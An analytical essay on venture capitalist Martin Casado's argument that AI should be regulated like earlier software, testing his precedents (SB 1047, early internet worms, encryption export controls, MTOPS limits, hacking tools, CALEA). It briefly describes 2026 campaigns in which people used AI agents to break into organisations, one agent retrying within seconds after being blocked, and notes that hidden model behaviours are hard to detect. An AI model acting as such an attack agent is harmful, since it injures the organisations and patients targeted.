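# Martin Casado's comparisons of AI regulation to earlier internet and software policy

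## Who Martin Casado is and what the argument from precedent says

Martin Casado is a computer scientist and a general partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Since late 2023 he has campaigned against laws aimed at AI model development. His case rests largely on history. He argues that governments have dealt with computers for decades, through the arrival of the internet, the fights over encryption and the growth of social media, and that the approach that served them best was to punish harmful conduct and leave the underlying technology alone. He wants AI to get the same treatment until someone shows that it creates a kind of danger earlier computer systems did not.

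Casado's comparisons draw on his own career. According to the notes for a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he worked on large-scale simulations for the US Department of Defense and then with the intelligence community on networking and cybersecurity. At Stanford, where he began a doctorate in 2003, he helped pioneer software-defined networking, which moves control of a network from individual switches into software. He co-founded Nicira and was its chief technology officer; VMware later bought the company. By his own account, he also helped create and teach a Stanford course on cybersecurity policy with William Perry, secretary of defense under President Clinton. He cites that course when he explains how people at the time decided whether the internet needed new rules.

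He now leads a16z's infrastructure practice, and the firm stands to gain or lose by the laws he discusses. In 2024 he said that a16z "probably" had the largest portfolio of AI companies, and that he worked with private firms planning training runs of $100 million. That December he told an audience, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). This interest is a good reason to check his history against other records, though it does not make that history wrong.

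### SB 1047

Much of the argument took shape in the fight over SB 1047, a bill proposed by California State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024 that would have put safety duties on the developers of the costliest AI models. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The first condition is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the amount of computation. The developer had to write a safety protocol before training, build in the means to shut the model down, and assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable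 risk of such harm. The state's attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones, in addition to damages.

Liability under the bill therefore required breaking a duty, most often a duty of reasonable care, and misuse by a customer would not have been enough by itself. Casado thought the duties were too vague for this requirement to be very reassuring. He expected large companies to stop releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and thought startups and academics would suffer most.

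Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons that only partly matched Casado's. Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's size threshold because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out another state law.

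### The argument, premise by premise

Casado has made his case in pieces. An early version is Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, which he submitted on 6 December 2023 to a Senate forum on AI risk. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* also lists Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who later backed SB 1047. There Casado asked for policy grounded in evidence and credited open-source software with the success of the internet, but he offered no test for when a new rule is justified. The test came in two podcasts of 2024. One was an August interview with a colleague at a16z, Sriram Krishnan, in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*; the other was The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, in which the host, Nathan Labenz, disagreed with him at length. The written version is an essay that Fortune (2024) published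 on 14 December and a16z reposted two days later: Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. The same test was a topic of Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, and Casado restated the whole case in January 2026 in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026). Put together, the statements give five steps:

1. AI systems are software.
2. Software already has decades of rules.
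3. A new rule must fit those rules, and must answer a marginal risk that someone has shown: a risk beyond what existing computer systems already allow.
4. Nobody has shown such a risk for AI.
5. So governments should, for now, regulate what people do with AI, and pay for research into its marginal risk.

On the first step, Casado told Labenz that he did not know what separates AI from software, and that the definitions in proposed laws would catch any non-trivial program. SB 1047's definition was broad, covering machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. But the bill's main duties began only at the compute threshold, so the broad definition mattered less than he suggested.

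Labenz's better objection was that developers train models, whereas earlier engineers wrote programs, and that developers often cannot tell beforehand what a model will be able to do. Casado answered that the builders of the internet could not foresee its effects either, and that no general method exists for working out what any given program will do from its instructions. This is a sounder reply than the one in his Senate statement, where he wrote that recent advances had "solved" the problem of explaining how models reason. Labenz pointed out that no tool could reliably find a hidden behaviour in a model's parameters. Casado's answer about the internet and programs shows only that unpredictable systems are not new, and leaves open whether more capable ones need more testing.

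The record in the second step is 20, 30, "30 to 40" or 70 years long, depending on the telling, but its contents matter more than its length. Casado mentions the rules for software in cars, aircraft and medical devices, and in the essay he adds the police task force on internet crimes against children and the extension of lawful wiretapping to computer systems. Labenz observed that software in aircraft and medical devices goes through heavy testing before anyone relies on it. So the existing rules already impose duties on makers before any harm occurs. Casado doesn't object to this, because those duties depend on where the software will run.

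Casado cares about the distinction between use-based regulation, which applies to what people do with a technology, whatever tool they choose, and development-level regulation, which applies to building or releasing it. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, gives the firm's standard account in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He argues that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how to make hammers. He claims that lawmakers treated the internet the same way, leaving its basic protocols alone and holding applications and users to account.

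The line is harder to draw for a company such as OpenAI, which trains a model and also sells ChatGPT. When Perault asked about this case on the 2026 podcast, Casado did not say where one ends and the other begins. He said that if someone showed a method of development to be damaging, it would make sense to forbid it, giving the example of a system that its makers could not contain. Earlier he had agreed with Labenz that a company selling an autonomous telephone agent should make sure it refuses plainly criminal requests, which is a duty on the supplier before any crime takes place. His position is therefore less absolute than the slogan, and it depends largely on what counts as showing a risk.

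Casado argues on the a16z podcast that the burden of proof should lie with the people who want a new rule, because nobody can write a good rule without knowing what has changed. The rule may miss the harm or make it worse, and it will probably slow useful work. He bases this on a more general view of precedent, in which present policy is an equilibrium between many competing aims and is too complicated to change safely on intuition. His example is open-weight AI. Some experts wanted to restrict American open models so as not to help China, and Chinese developers then took the lead in open models anyway. The example is suggestive but weak evidence, since Casado himself grants that regulation was only part of the cause and that a country in second place would be expected to favour open releases.

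The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Casado told Sriram Krishnan that AI would have to change what people can do "relative to software connected to a network". He thinks the early internet met that standard because it brought the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and what he calls asymmetry, meaning that the countries that relied most on networks became the most exposed to attack through them. He sees nothing comparable in AI. In the essay he recalls that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He adds that deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, had not swung the 2024 presidential election.

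He also cites Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, who by his account regards the marginal risk of AI as an open research question. Casado goes further when he writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", since an open question does not establish that there is no marginal risk. Song's conclusion is also not quite the same as his. Brice reports that the policy proposal Song co-wrote asks for greater transparency about how developers design and build their models, which is a request at the development level. The fourth step also depends on the evidence available at the time. Casado made the claim in 2024 and repeated it without qualification in January 2026, and one well-documented case could disprove it without affecting the other steps.

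Casado still supports some regulation of AI. He told Labenz that regulating software is "very important" and that he is not a libertarian. He named three targets to Krishnan: deepfakes, for their political and social effects; child sexual abuse material, where he would make any use of AI "totally illegal"; and personal data that a model might disclose. He said he would start with these applications if he feared that research on marginal risk would not arrive in time. This is a small concession to acting before the evidence is complete, as long as the rule applies to a use of AI.

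### Where "marginal risk" comes from

Casado credits academics with the approach and did not coin the term. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, including Song, gave it the form it has in this debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked how much open-weight models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. Several of the same researchers had already recommended the idea in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

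Their method, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, establishes how much risk exists without open models, lists the defences already in place, presents evidence of the risk open models add, estimates how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily mistaken.

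They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not sharply change the balance between attack and defence. They found considerable marginal risk for fake intimate images. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open models let non-experts produce convincing pictures of a specific person, and the researchers saw no good defence emerging.

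Casado's definition is stricter than that of Kapoor and colleagues, who measure a quantity that may be small or large. His essay defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that a new technology introduces and that "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy". Photoshop already made it possible to create fake intimate images, so AI has not created a new class of harm, but it has made an old one much easier to commit. The marginal risk is therefore considerable by the academics' measure, while it is doubtful that there is any by Casado's. A model that made a familiar type of cyberattack ten times cheaper would raise the same difficulty.

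His wording also builds the policy conclusion into the definition. If a risk counts only when it requires a change in policy, "no marginal risk" could mean either that AI adds no danger or that it adds a good deal that existing law can handle. Casado himself added the rule that lawmakers should wait for a finding of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues offered a way to assess known kinds of misuse. They set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over and warned that the method cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

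SB 1047 also contained a marginal-risk test, though its opponents seldom mentioned it. The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. Both sides accepted that AI should be compared with what already exists. They disagreed over whether developers should make the comparison before releasing a model or researchers should make it before the legislature acts. The debate continued after the bill. In July 2026, an opinion piece in Fortune defended open models by asking whether they add "meaningful risk beyond what is already available", which is closer to the academics' version than to Casado's.

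### What a historical comparison has to show

A precedent can support this argument only if the past policy was what Casado says it was. If lawmakers placed duties on the makers of a technology, that episode cannot serve as an example of regulating use alone.

The argument also requires that the earlier policy worked, which is hard to establish. The internet grew enormously under light rules, but that growth does not show how much harm different rules would have prevented, or whether they would have stopped the growth. Casado himself describes mixed results from past regulation. In the essay he writes that attempts to "regulate math" or to put backdoors (deliberate hidden ways in) into phones have failed every time, but he credits export restrictions on computer chips with "limited but likely positive outcomes" for the United States. Those restrictions limit access to hardware regardless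 of how the buyer intends to use it.

Last, the old case and the new one have to be alike in the respect that the argument depends on, which varies by comparison. A comparison with security tools works only if defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. The appeal to the early internet requires that a new kind of danger would appear early, and at a scale from which people could recover, before anyone had to write the rules.

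## The comparison with the early internet and its worms

Casado cites the early internet more often than any other precedent. He called it his "favorite example" while arguing with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, and presented it as a harder case than AI. By his account, asymmetry was one good reason for policymakers to treat the internet as something new, and worms were another, because they took out computers in hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and patients suffered. He says that after about ten years of discussion, policymakers still kept the technology open and regulated the industries that used it. Casado argues that neither reason has applied to AI so far, so it should not be treated more strictly than the internet was.

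Casado contrasts mutually assured destruction with asymmetry, in which heavily networked countries are more exposed to attack. Under that Cold War doctrine, each nuclear power could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither could gain by starting a war. The balance depended on both sides having about as much to lose. A country whose banks, hospitals and power companies run over the internet can suffer badly from an attack on its networks, while an opponent with few such systems has little to attack in return. Casado told Sriram Krishnan that this was a "big kind of risk posture difference". The United States could still respond with sanctions or conventional force.

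Casado accepts asymmetry as evidence that the internet carried a new risk, even though it describes how much damage an attack could do rather than damage already done. He is stricter about AI, and in the conversation with Labenz he dismissed fears about biological weapons as "theoretical threats". There is some basis for the difference, because anyone could observe that hospitals and banks were going online. But his position on the internet shows that he does not always require harm to have happened first.

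### From the Morris worm to WannaCry

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on 2 November 1988. He apparently wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is a guess, based on estimates at the time that about 60,000 computers were connected to the internet and that the worm had reached perhaps one in ten. The worm destroyed no files. The appeals court that later upheld Morris's conviction put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

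The official response fits Casado's account well. A jury convicted Morris under the federal computer crime statute, and in 1990 a judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Within weeks of the outbreak, the Pentagon's research agency set up the first computer emergency response team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, to collect reports of security flaws and help sites deal with attacks. Congress placed no new duties on the companies whose software the worm had exploited.

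The hospitals are harder to place in that period. The appeals court listed medical research facilities among the affected sites, along with universities and military installations, but the internet of 1988 was a research network and the web did not yet exist. Worms disrupted emergency services and patient care much later. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines, reaching most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It knocked out cash machines and forced emergency dispatchers near Seattle to work on paper. In November 2008 a worm called Mytob led three London hospitals to shut down their networks and send some ambulances elsewhere. The worst case for hospitals was WannaCry in May 2017. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), citing Britain's National Audit Office, reports that it disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts.

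Casado runs these events together. When he told Krishnan that the Morris worm "took out actual computers and critical infrastructure", and told Labenz about hospitals going down, he was joining a worm of 1988 to the damage of the 2000s, with the asymmetry debate of the 1990s in between. (He also said that worms were impossible before the internet "by definition", which is nearly right. They need a network, and a few experimental ones had already crawled around the internet's predecessor and a laboratory network at Xerox.)

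The Clinton administration published its policy of letting the private sector lead on internet commerce in 1997, before the worst worms appeared. Policymakers therefore chose to leave the technology alone before worms had disabled hospitals, when they had seen much less harm. Casado can fairly say that the United States largely kept to the policy after the damage arrived. That still supports his argument, though less strongly, because by then much of the economy depended on the internet as it was.

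Punishing the attackers also probably did little to end the worms. Prosecutors in the Philippines dropped the case against the suspected author of ILOVEYOU, which spread around the world by email in May 2000, because the country had no law against what he had done. Nobody has identified the author of Slammer. American prosecutors charged Russian military officers over NotPetya, a 2017 worm that did more than $10 billion of damage, but the officers were in Russia.

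Microsoft's changes to Windows better explain the decline of the worms. In *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, published by a16z, Lackey (2026) recalls that an unpatched Windows computer in the early 2000s could be compromised before it finished downloading security updates. He dates the decline to the late 2000s, when Microsoft's products had fewer flaws that attackers could exploit remotely. Ezra and Zhang, also writing for a16z, add that Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for two months to focus on security, then shipped an update that turned the firewall on by default.

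No statute made Microsoft do this, which fits Casado's case against new law. But the remedy required the developer to change its technology, and a policy aimed only at users and criminals would not have required that. Some governments have since decided that they cannot rely on developers to make such changes voluntarily. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 puts security duties on the makers of software and connected devices, regardless of how customers use them. The debate that Casado wants AI policy to build on is still going on, and part of it has moved towards regulating development.

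### Could anyone predict the internet?

Labenz objected to this comparison, arguing that developers often cannot tell what their trained models will be able to do. He added that companies put so much work into further training to get control of the result, and that the effort was "only sort of working".

Casado gave congestion collapse as a technical example to support his reply that nobody could foresee the internet's effects either. The designers of TCP, the protocol that controls how computers send data across the internet, worried that machines would all detect a problem, back off, and then start sending again at the same moment, with unknown consequences for the whole network.

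Something close to this happened in October 1986, when the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California campus next to it slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. An overloaded network delays or drops data. Computers that get no acknowledgement send the same data again, and the copies add to the load until very little of what arrives is new. Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, and his colleague Michael Karels worked out the cause and changed TCP so that computers send less when data goes missing. The fix spread with new versions of the software, without any regulator being involved.

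This is good evidence that people can run a system they don't fully understand, watch it fail and repair it, but it doesn't completely answer Labenz. People had written the rules that TCP followed, so Jacobson could read them and change the ones that caused the trouble. The surprise came from thousands of machines following those rules at once. Models also produce surprises of that sort when millions of people use them. But unlike Jacobson, their developers can't tell what even a single model will be able to do on its own by reading its parameters.

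The internet also differs from AI models in a practical way that bears more directly on regulation. It grew as one network after another joined, so no responsible party could have tested the finished system before the public used it. Casado's history is a fair warning against expecting too much of tests, which will certainly miss some of what a model can do. But a model has a developer and a release date, so someone can test it before the public gets access.

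### The comparison in 2026

In September 2026, Casado and Sarah Wang, another a16z partner, spoke with Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the data company Databricks, in what a16z describes as a conversation about AI risk, recursive self-improvement and cybersecurity. Casado said that by this stage in its development, the internet had already caused tens of billions of dollars in damage from worms, and that AI had caused nothing comparable.

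Whether the first half is true depends on when one starts counting. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI of the kind most people use was not quite four years old. The internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995, and four years later the most notorious outbreak was Melissa, an email virus that American prosecutors blamed for about $80 million of damage. Estimates first reached the billions with ILOVEYOU the following year. For 2003 alone, one consulting firm put the worldwide cost of worms and viruses at $13 billion, though the Congressional Research Service warned that such estimates rested largely on anecdote. "Tens of billions" is therefore plausible for an internet seven or eight years into commercial use. That is a fair match for AI if one counts from GPT-2 in 2019, which few people outside the field ever used, but if one counts from ChatGPT, Casado has compared AI with an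 internet that was several years older.

The second half of the claim holds up better, at least on damage. The largest AI-run campaign that Ezra and Zhang describe began on 31 August 2026, when one person launched a few hundred AI agents. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's account of a separate campaign, in which an attacker using AI agents broke into at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations and took medical records from at least one. These are serious crimes, and the second hit the sector that Casado uses to show how bad the internet was. But counts of organisations can't be converted into dollars, and a few hundred compromised schools and offices fall far short of the damage NotPetya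 did. Slammer also reached far more machines.

The comparison is closer on speed. The agents in the August campaign took less than four hours to get from an empty workspace to their first break-in, and once the main attack started, they compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Slammer spread faster, but its author had about six months after the flaw was published to prepare, and WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft issued a fix. AI has shortened the preparation stage, when defenders used to have time to act.

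It is less clear how much of the change is due to AI. Ezra and Zhang cite figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack on it fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. By 2025, attacks came an average of seven days *before* disclosure. Ezra and Zhang note that professional attackers had got ahead of the fixes before AI agents existed. They argue that AI lets many more people attack before flaws are fixed and makes every step cheaper. Small organisations had always suffered indiscriminate mass attacks, but they had largely escaped hands-on ones because they were not worth a skilled person's time, and they are now losing that protection.

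This is a marginal risk, meaning a danger beyond what existing tools allow. Casado, who asks for a new type of threat, could reply that skilled people were already breaking into schools and hospitals. The detail hardest for him to answer may be from the Argentine case, where an agent tried something different 29 seconds after the victim's defences blocked its first attempt. Slammer could only repeat the one attack its author had given it, and a human intruder can adapt but not against hundreds of targets at once. An attack that both spreads widely and adjusts to each victim is arguably new, at least as much as the 1988 worm was.

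The internet's asymmetry also has a counterpart in AI. On 22 October 2026 a16z's infrastructure team, which Casado leads, warned the companies it invests in that attackers were finding and exploiting flaws at an unprecedented rate. In the message, which *Patch or Die* (de la Garza and Lackey, 2026) made public the next day, the team called every AI agent inside a company "an insider threat", because corporate defences are designed to stop outside attackers. If that is right, companies become more exposed as they adopt more AI, which is nearly how Casado explains the internet's asymmetry. The team also advised companies to consider delaying new products until they had fixed every known vulnerability. This advice is voluntary and concerns ordinary software, but it would have developers act before release.

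Ezra and Zhang report a debate inside a16z between people who foresee a bad decade and people who think they have seen this before. Ezra and Zhang expect outbreaks on the scale of those in 2003 and 2017, but do not think the power grid or the internet will go down. Lackey predicts that worms will return, this time written mostly to make money. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who advises a16z, said on the a16z AI Policy Brief that the threat landscape "is fundamentally changed", and that defence might improve for the same reason.

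If these forecasts are right, Casado can no longer claim that AI has done much less harm than the internet had, but he can still make the simpler argument that similar harm should get similar treatment. It then matters more what worked against the worms, and that history supports him less. Microsoft could change the software on much of the world's computers, whereas Ezra and Zhang note that today's exposed systems come from thousands of vendors and include millions of installations that nobody supports. Their sequel, *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (2026), concludes that faster patching will not close the gap and calls for products and policies that protect systems that cannot be patched quickly.

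Such a programme would put most of the work on the people who run and sell vulnerable systems, and Casado could support it without conceding any of his position. The few companies that make the most capable models are AI's closest equivalent to Microsoft, since they can change a model for all their customers at once. But the August campaign used a cheap open-weight model, whose developer can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

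## Encryption, limits on computing power and hacking tools

Casado and his colleagues make two different claims about how governments treated earlier computer technology. Perault says lawmakers punished misuse and left the technology itself alone. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal and policy officer and a former prosecutor, said much the same on a16z's podcast in January 2026. Casado, in his Fortune essay, says governments did try to control the technology, by regulating mathematics and demanding backdoors, and failed every time. Both claims can't be true of the same episode, because if lawmakers had left encryption alone, for example, its history couldn't be evidence that controlling it fails.

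### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) recount in *Doomed to Repeat History?* that the State Department usually refused licences for keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the number. Americans could use any encryption at home, but many companies could not afford to make two versions of a product, so their American customers got the weak one too.

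In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough of the phones to make them the standard. Two of the 320 public comments were favourable. In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the backdoor. Each chip sent a block of data that let police find the key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a code of only 16 bits. A caller could therefore try fake blocks until one passed, and use the chip's strong encryption without giving the government access.

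The administration then offered to relax the export limits for companies that left their customers' keys with approved third parties. A group of leading cryptographers concluded in 1997 that any such system would be less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption. Foreign governments declined to adopt the idea.

Meanwhile, the Justice Department spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who had written a free encryption program called PGP, because copies had reached users abroad. It closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 over the rule that he needed a licence to publish his own encryption program. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that a district judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.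 An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the district judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but his victory was less complete than people often remember, because the case left no binding appeal ruling against licensing code.

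The government had moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export almost any retail product, whatever its key length. By then more than 500 foreign companies were making or selling encryption products. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that key escrow, the policy of keeping copies of keys for the police, failed mainly because industry warned that it would hold back American technology firms abroad. Ramaswamy partly credits PGP, which showed people how useful encryption was.

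This history strongly supports Casado on backdoors, and it also supports his warning that such policies can weaken security. In 2015 researchers found two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could make modern browsers and websites fall back on the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which some software still accepted. But his claim that the policies failed every time is too strong. As Kehl and colleagues note, officials wanted the export limits to delay the spread of strong encryption, and for years Microsoft, Apple and others did ship weaker products abroad, so the limits achieved some delay, though they also did serious harm.

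The episode is a less certain guide to AI. One person could write an encryption program, and the code could fit in a book. (The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a printed book of such code, but not a floppy disk with the same code.) The most capable AI models need enormous amounts of specialised hardware, so a government can find their developers before release. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the comparison with PGP is much closer. A backdoor also makes a product less secure for every customer, unlike a duty to test a model before release.

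### Limits on computing power

Casado told Sriram Krishnan in 2024 that limits on computing power in the late 1990s were a "laughably bad idea that just basically went away". He was almost certainly thinking of the export controls on high-performance computers, which were meant to keep countries such as China and Russia from using American machines for weapons work. The controls measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Buyers in western Europe and Japan faced few restrictions, and buyers in Iran and North Korea could get almost nothing. Sales to a middle group of countries, including China, India and Russia, needed a licence if the computer exceeded a threshold. That threshold rose as follows:

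| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

By 1999 an ordinary desktop could exceed the limit for military buyers, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a computer the government classed as a weapon. The congressional auditor, GAO, called the system ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000) for a more basic reason: a buyer could link many weaker, uncontrolled machines into one powerful one. This is good evidence for Casado's argument. But GAO also criticised the government for raising the limits. Its *Export Controls* (2002) found that officials had justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by saying that ten companies would soon sell such machines, when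 only one was making them. Limits remained, and in 2004 a panel of government and industry experts agreed on a better measure to replace MTOPS.

The controls applied only to exports, and an American company could build a computer of any size and sell it at home. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about rules for developing a technology. They are much closer to the restrictions on exporting advanced chips, which Casado thinks have probably done some good. *High Performance Computers* (2002), from the Commerce Department's report on its export controls, suggests how he could hold both views. It explains that controls are easy to enforce on the most advanced machines, which few companies make, and hard to enforce on mass-market ones. The best AI chips are still in the first category.

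Casado directly links the compute thresholds in AI policy to the 1990s limits on computing power. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In August 2024, Casado told Krishnan that the industry, including small companies, had caught up within a year and a half. The order was only ten months old then, and Meta's largest model had used about 4 × 10^25 operations. His claim was premature, but the timing was nearly right for one company. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3 passed the threshold in February 2025, 16 months after the order. xAI was not a small company, however, and President Trump had revoked the order in January.

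His larger objection is that a model's size doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. On The Cognitive Revolution he said there was "no correlation between danger and compute". He argued to Krishnan that someone could spend $1 million training a small model on classified data to do something terrible, while a $100 million model might be harmless. He even thought large models might be safer, because they average over so much material that they can't produce anything new.

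Casado is right that small models can be dangerous. Biden's order allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The break-ins of August 2026 relied on a cheap open-weight model, which suggests that a rule aimed at the largest models would miss much crime. But the averaging argument has become less convincing. The AI systems that found new weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 were general models from the leading developers. More training computation, along with better methods and data, has usually made general models more capable, and what a criminal can do with a model depends partly on how capable it is.

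A threshold can also be useful for picking out the few developers who must check their models for danger, even if it can't identify which models are dangerous. Developers know the number before training starts, and a rough correlation with danger is enough if the duties are modest and someone updates the number. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can change the figure. California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 that Newsom signed in 2025, uses 10^26 but keeps its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which answers much of Casado's concern for startups. Neither figure includes the computation a model uses after training, when it can work longer on a hard problem, so both may become outdated much as MTOPS did.

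### Hacking tools

Labenz asked Casado whether Meta should bear any responsibility if it released an open model without proper safeguards and a criminal used it to trick people into giving up personal details. Casado compared the model to Nmap and Metasploit. Nmap, released in 1997, probes a network to find which machines are running and what services they offer. Metasploit, released in 2003, supplies working attacks that a user can aim at a chosen target. Criminals use both tools, as do security staff trying to find weaknesses first. Casado recalled a long argument over such tools, which ended with a decision to prosecute the criminals rather than the toolmakers. Companies such as Tenable then grew out of this kind of software.

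The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mostly works as he describes. It punishes people who enter computers without permission, or who deliberately damage one by knowingly sending it a program. Ramaswamy explained on the podcast that writing malicious software is not a crime in itself, because the same code may help a company test its defences.

Other laws do apply to people who make the tools. A federal wiretapping statute bans making, selling or advertising devices designed mainly for secret interception. In 2019 Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who had stopped WannaCry, pleaded guilty to two charges, one of them under that statute, over Kronos, a program for stealing bank logins that he had helped write and an associate had sold. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw making or distributing programs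 "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if the maker or distributor intends them to be used that way. The United States ratified it in 2006 but reserved the right not to apply this article to tools for damaging data or systems.

The treaty exempts authorised security testing, which is how Nmap and Metasploit can remain legal. Even so, some researchers took their tools offline for fear of prosecution when Germany adopted its version in 2007, which supports Casado's view that such laws can deter defenders. However, his own proposal resembles the treaty's rule. He told Labenz that general-purpose models should be free of liability but that it would be wrong to build one purposely for something illegal, and he called this stricter than the old treatment of hacking tools. In 2026, when Perault gave a model made for fraud as an example of development the law should forbid, Casado replied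 that "even that would be use". If building a tool for criminals counts as using it, then "regulate use, not development" rules out much less regulation than it seems to.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 is a harder case for a16z because Congress regulated a technology and has kept the rule for more than a quarter of a century. The law bans the distribution of tools designed mainly to get around copy protection, even if the recipient never infringes a copyright. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against publishing it. The law did cause harm of the kind Casado fears. The same year, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper on flaws in music protection after the recording industry threatened to sue him, although he presented it a few months later.

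### Duties to build systems a certain way

Casado praises the extension of lawful wiretapping to computer systems, which was itself a rule about design. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in 1994, required telephone companies to build networks that let them pick out a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police. Regulators extended it to broadband and many internet phone services in 2005. The duty applies to every network the law covers, before anyone commits a crime. But Congress left a large gap for encryption. Kehl and colleagues explain that a carrier doesn't have to decrypt messages when its customers hold the keys.

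Praising CALEA is hard to reconcile with saying that backdoors always fail. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telephone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. Police access had given foreign spies something valuable to steal, as cryptographers had warned in the 1990s. Casado may think that the benefit to investigators outweighs this risk. If so, weighing benefits against risks in the same way could justify some duties on AI developers.

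Aircraft software fits his position better. American regulators accept a standard, DO-178C, that sorts software into five levels by what would happen if it failed. At the highest level, where a failure could bring down the plane, the maker must trace every requirement to the code and its tests, and show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The same code would not have to meet this standard in a video game. But a general-purpose AI model can be used in many settings, and its developer may never learn of most of them. The company that puts the model in an aircraft could do the testing only if the developer provides enough information about how the model was trained and how it fails.

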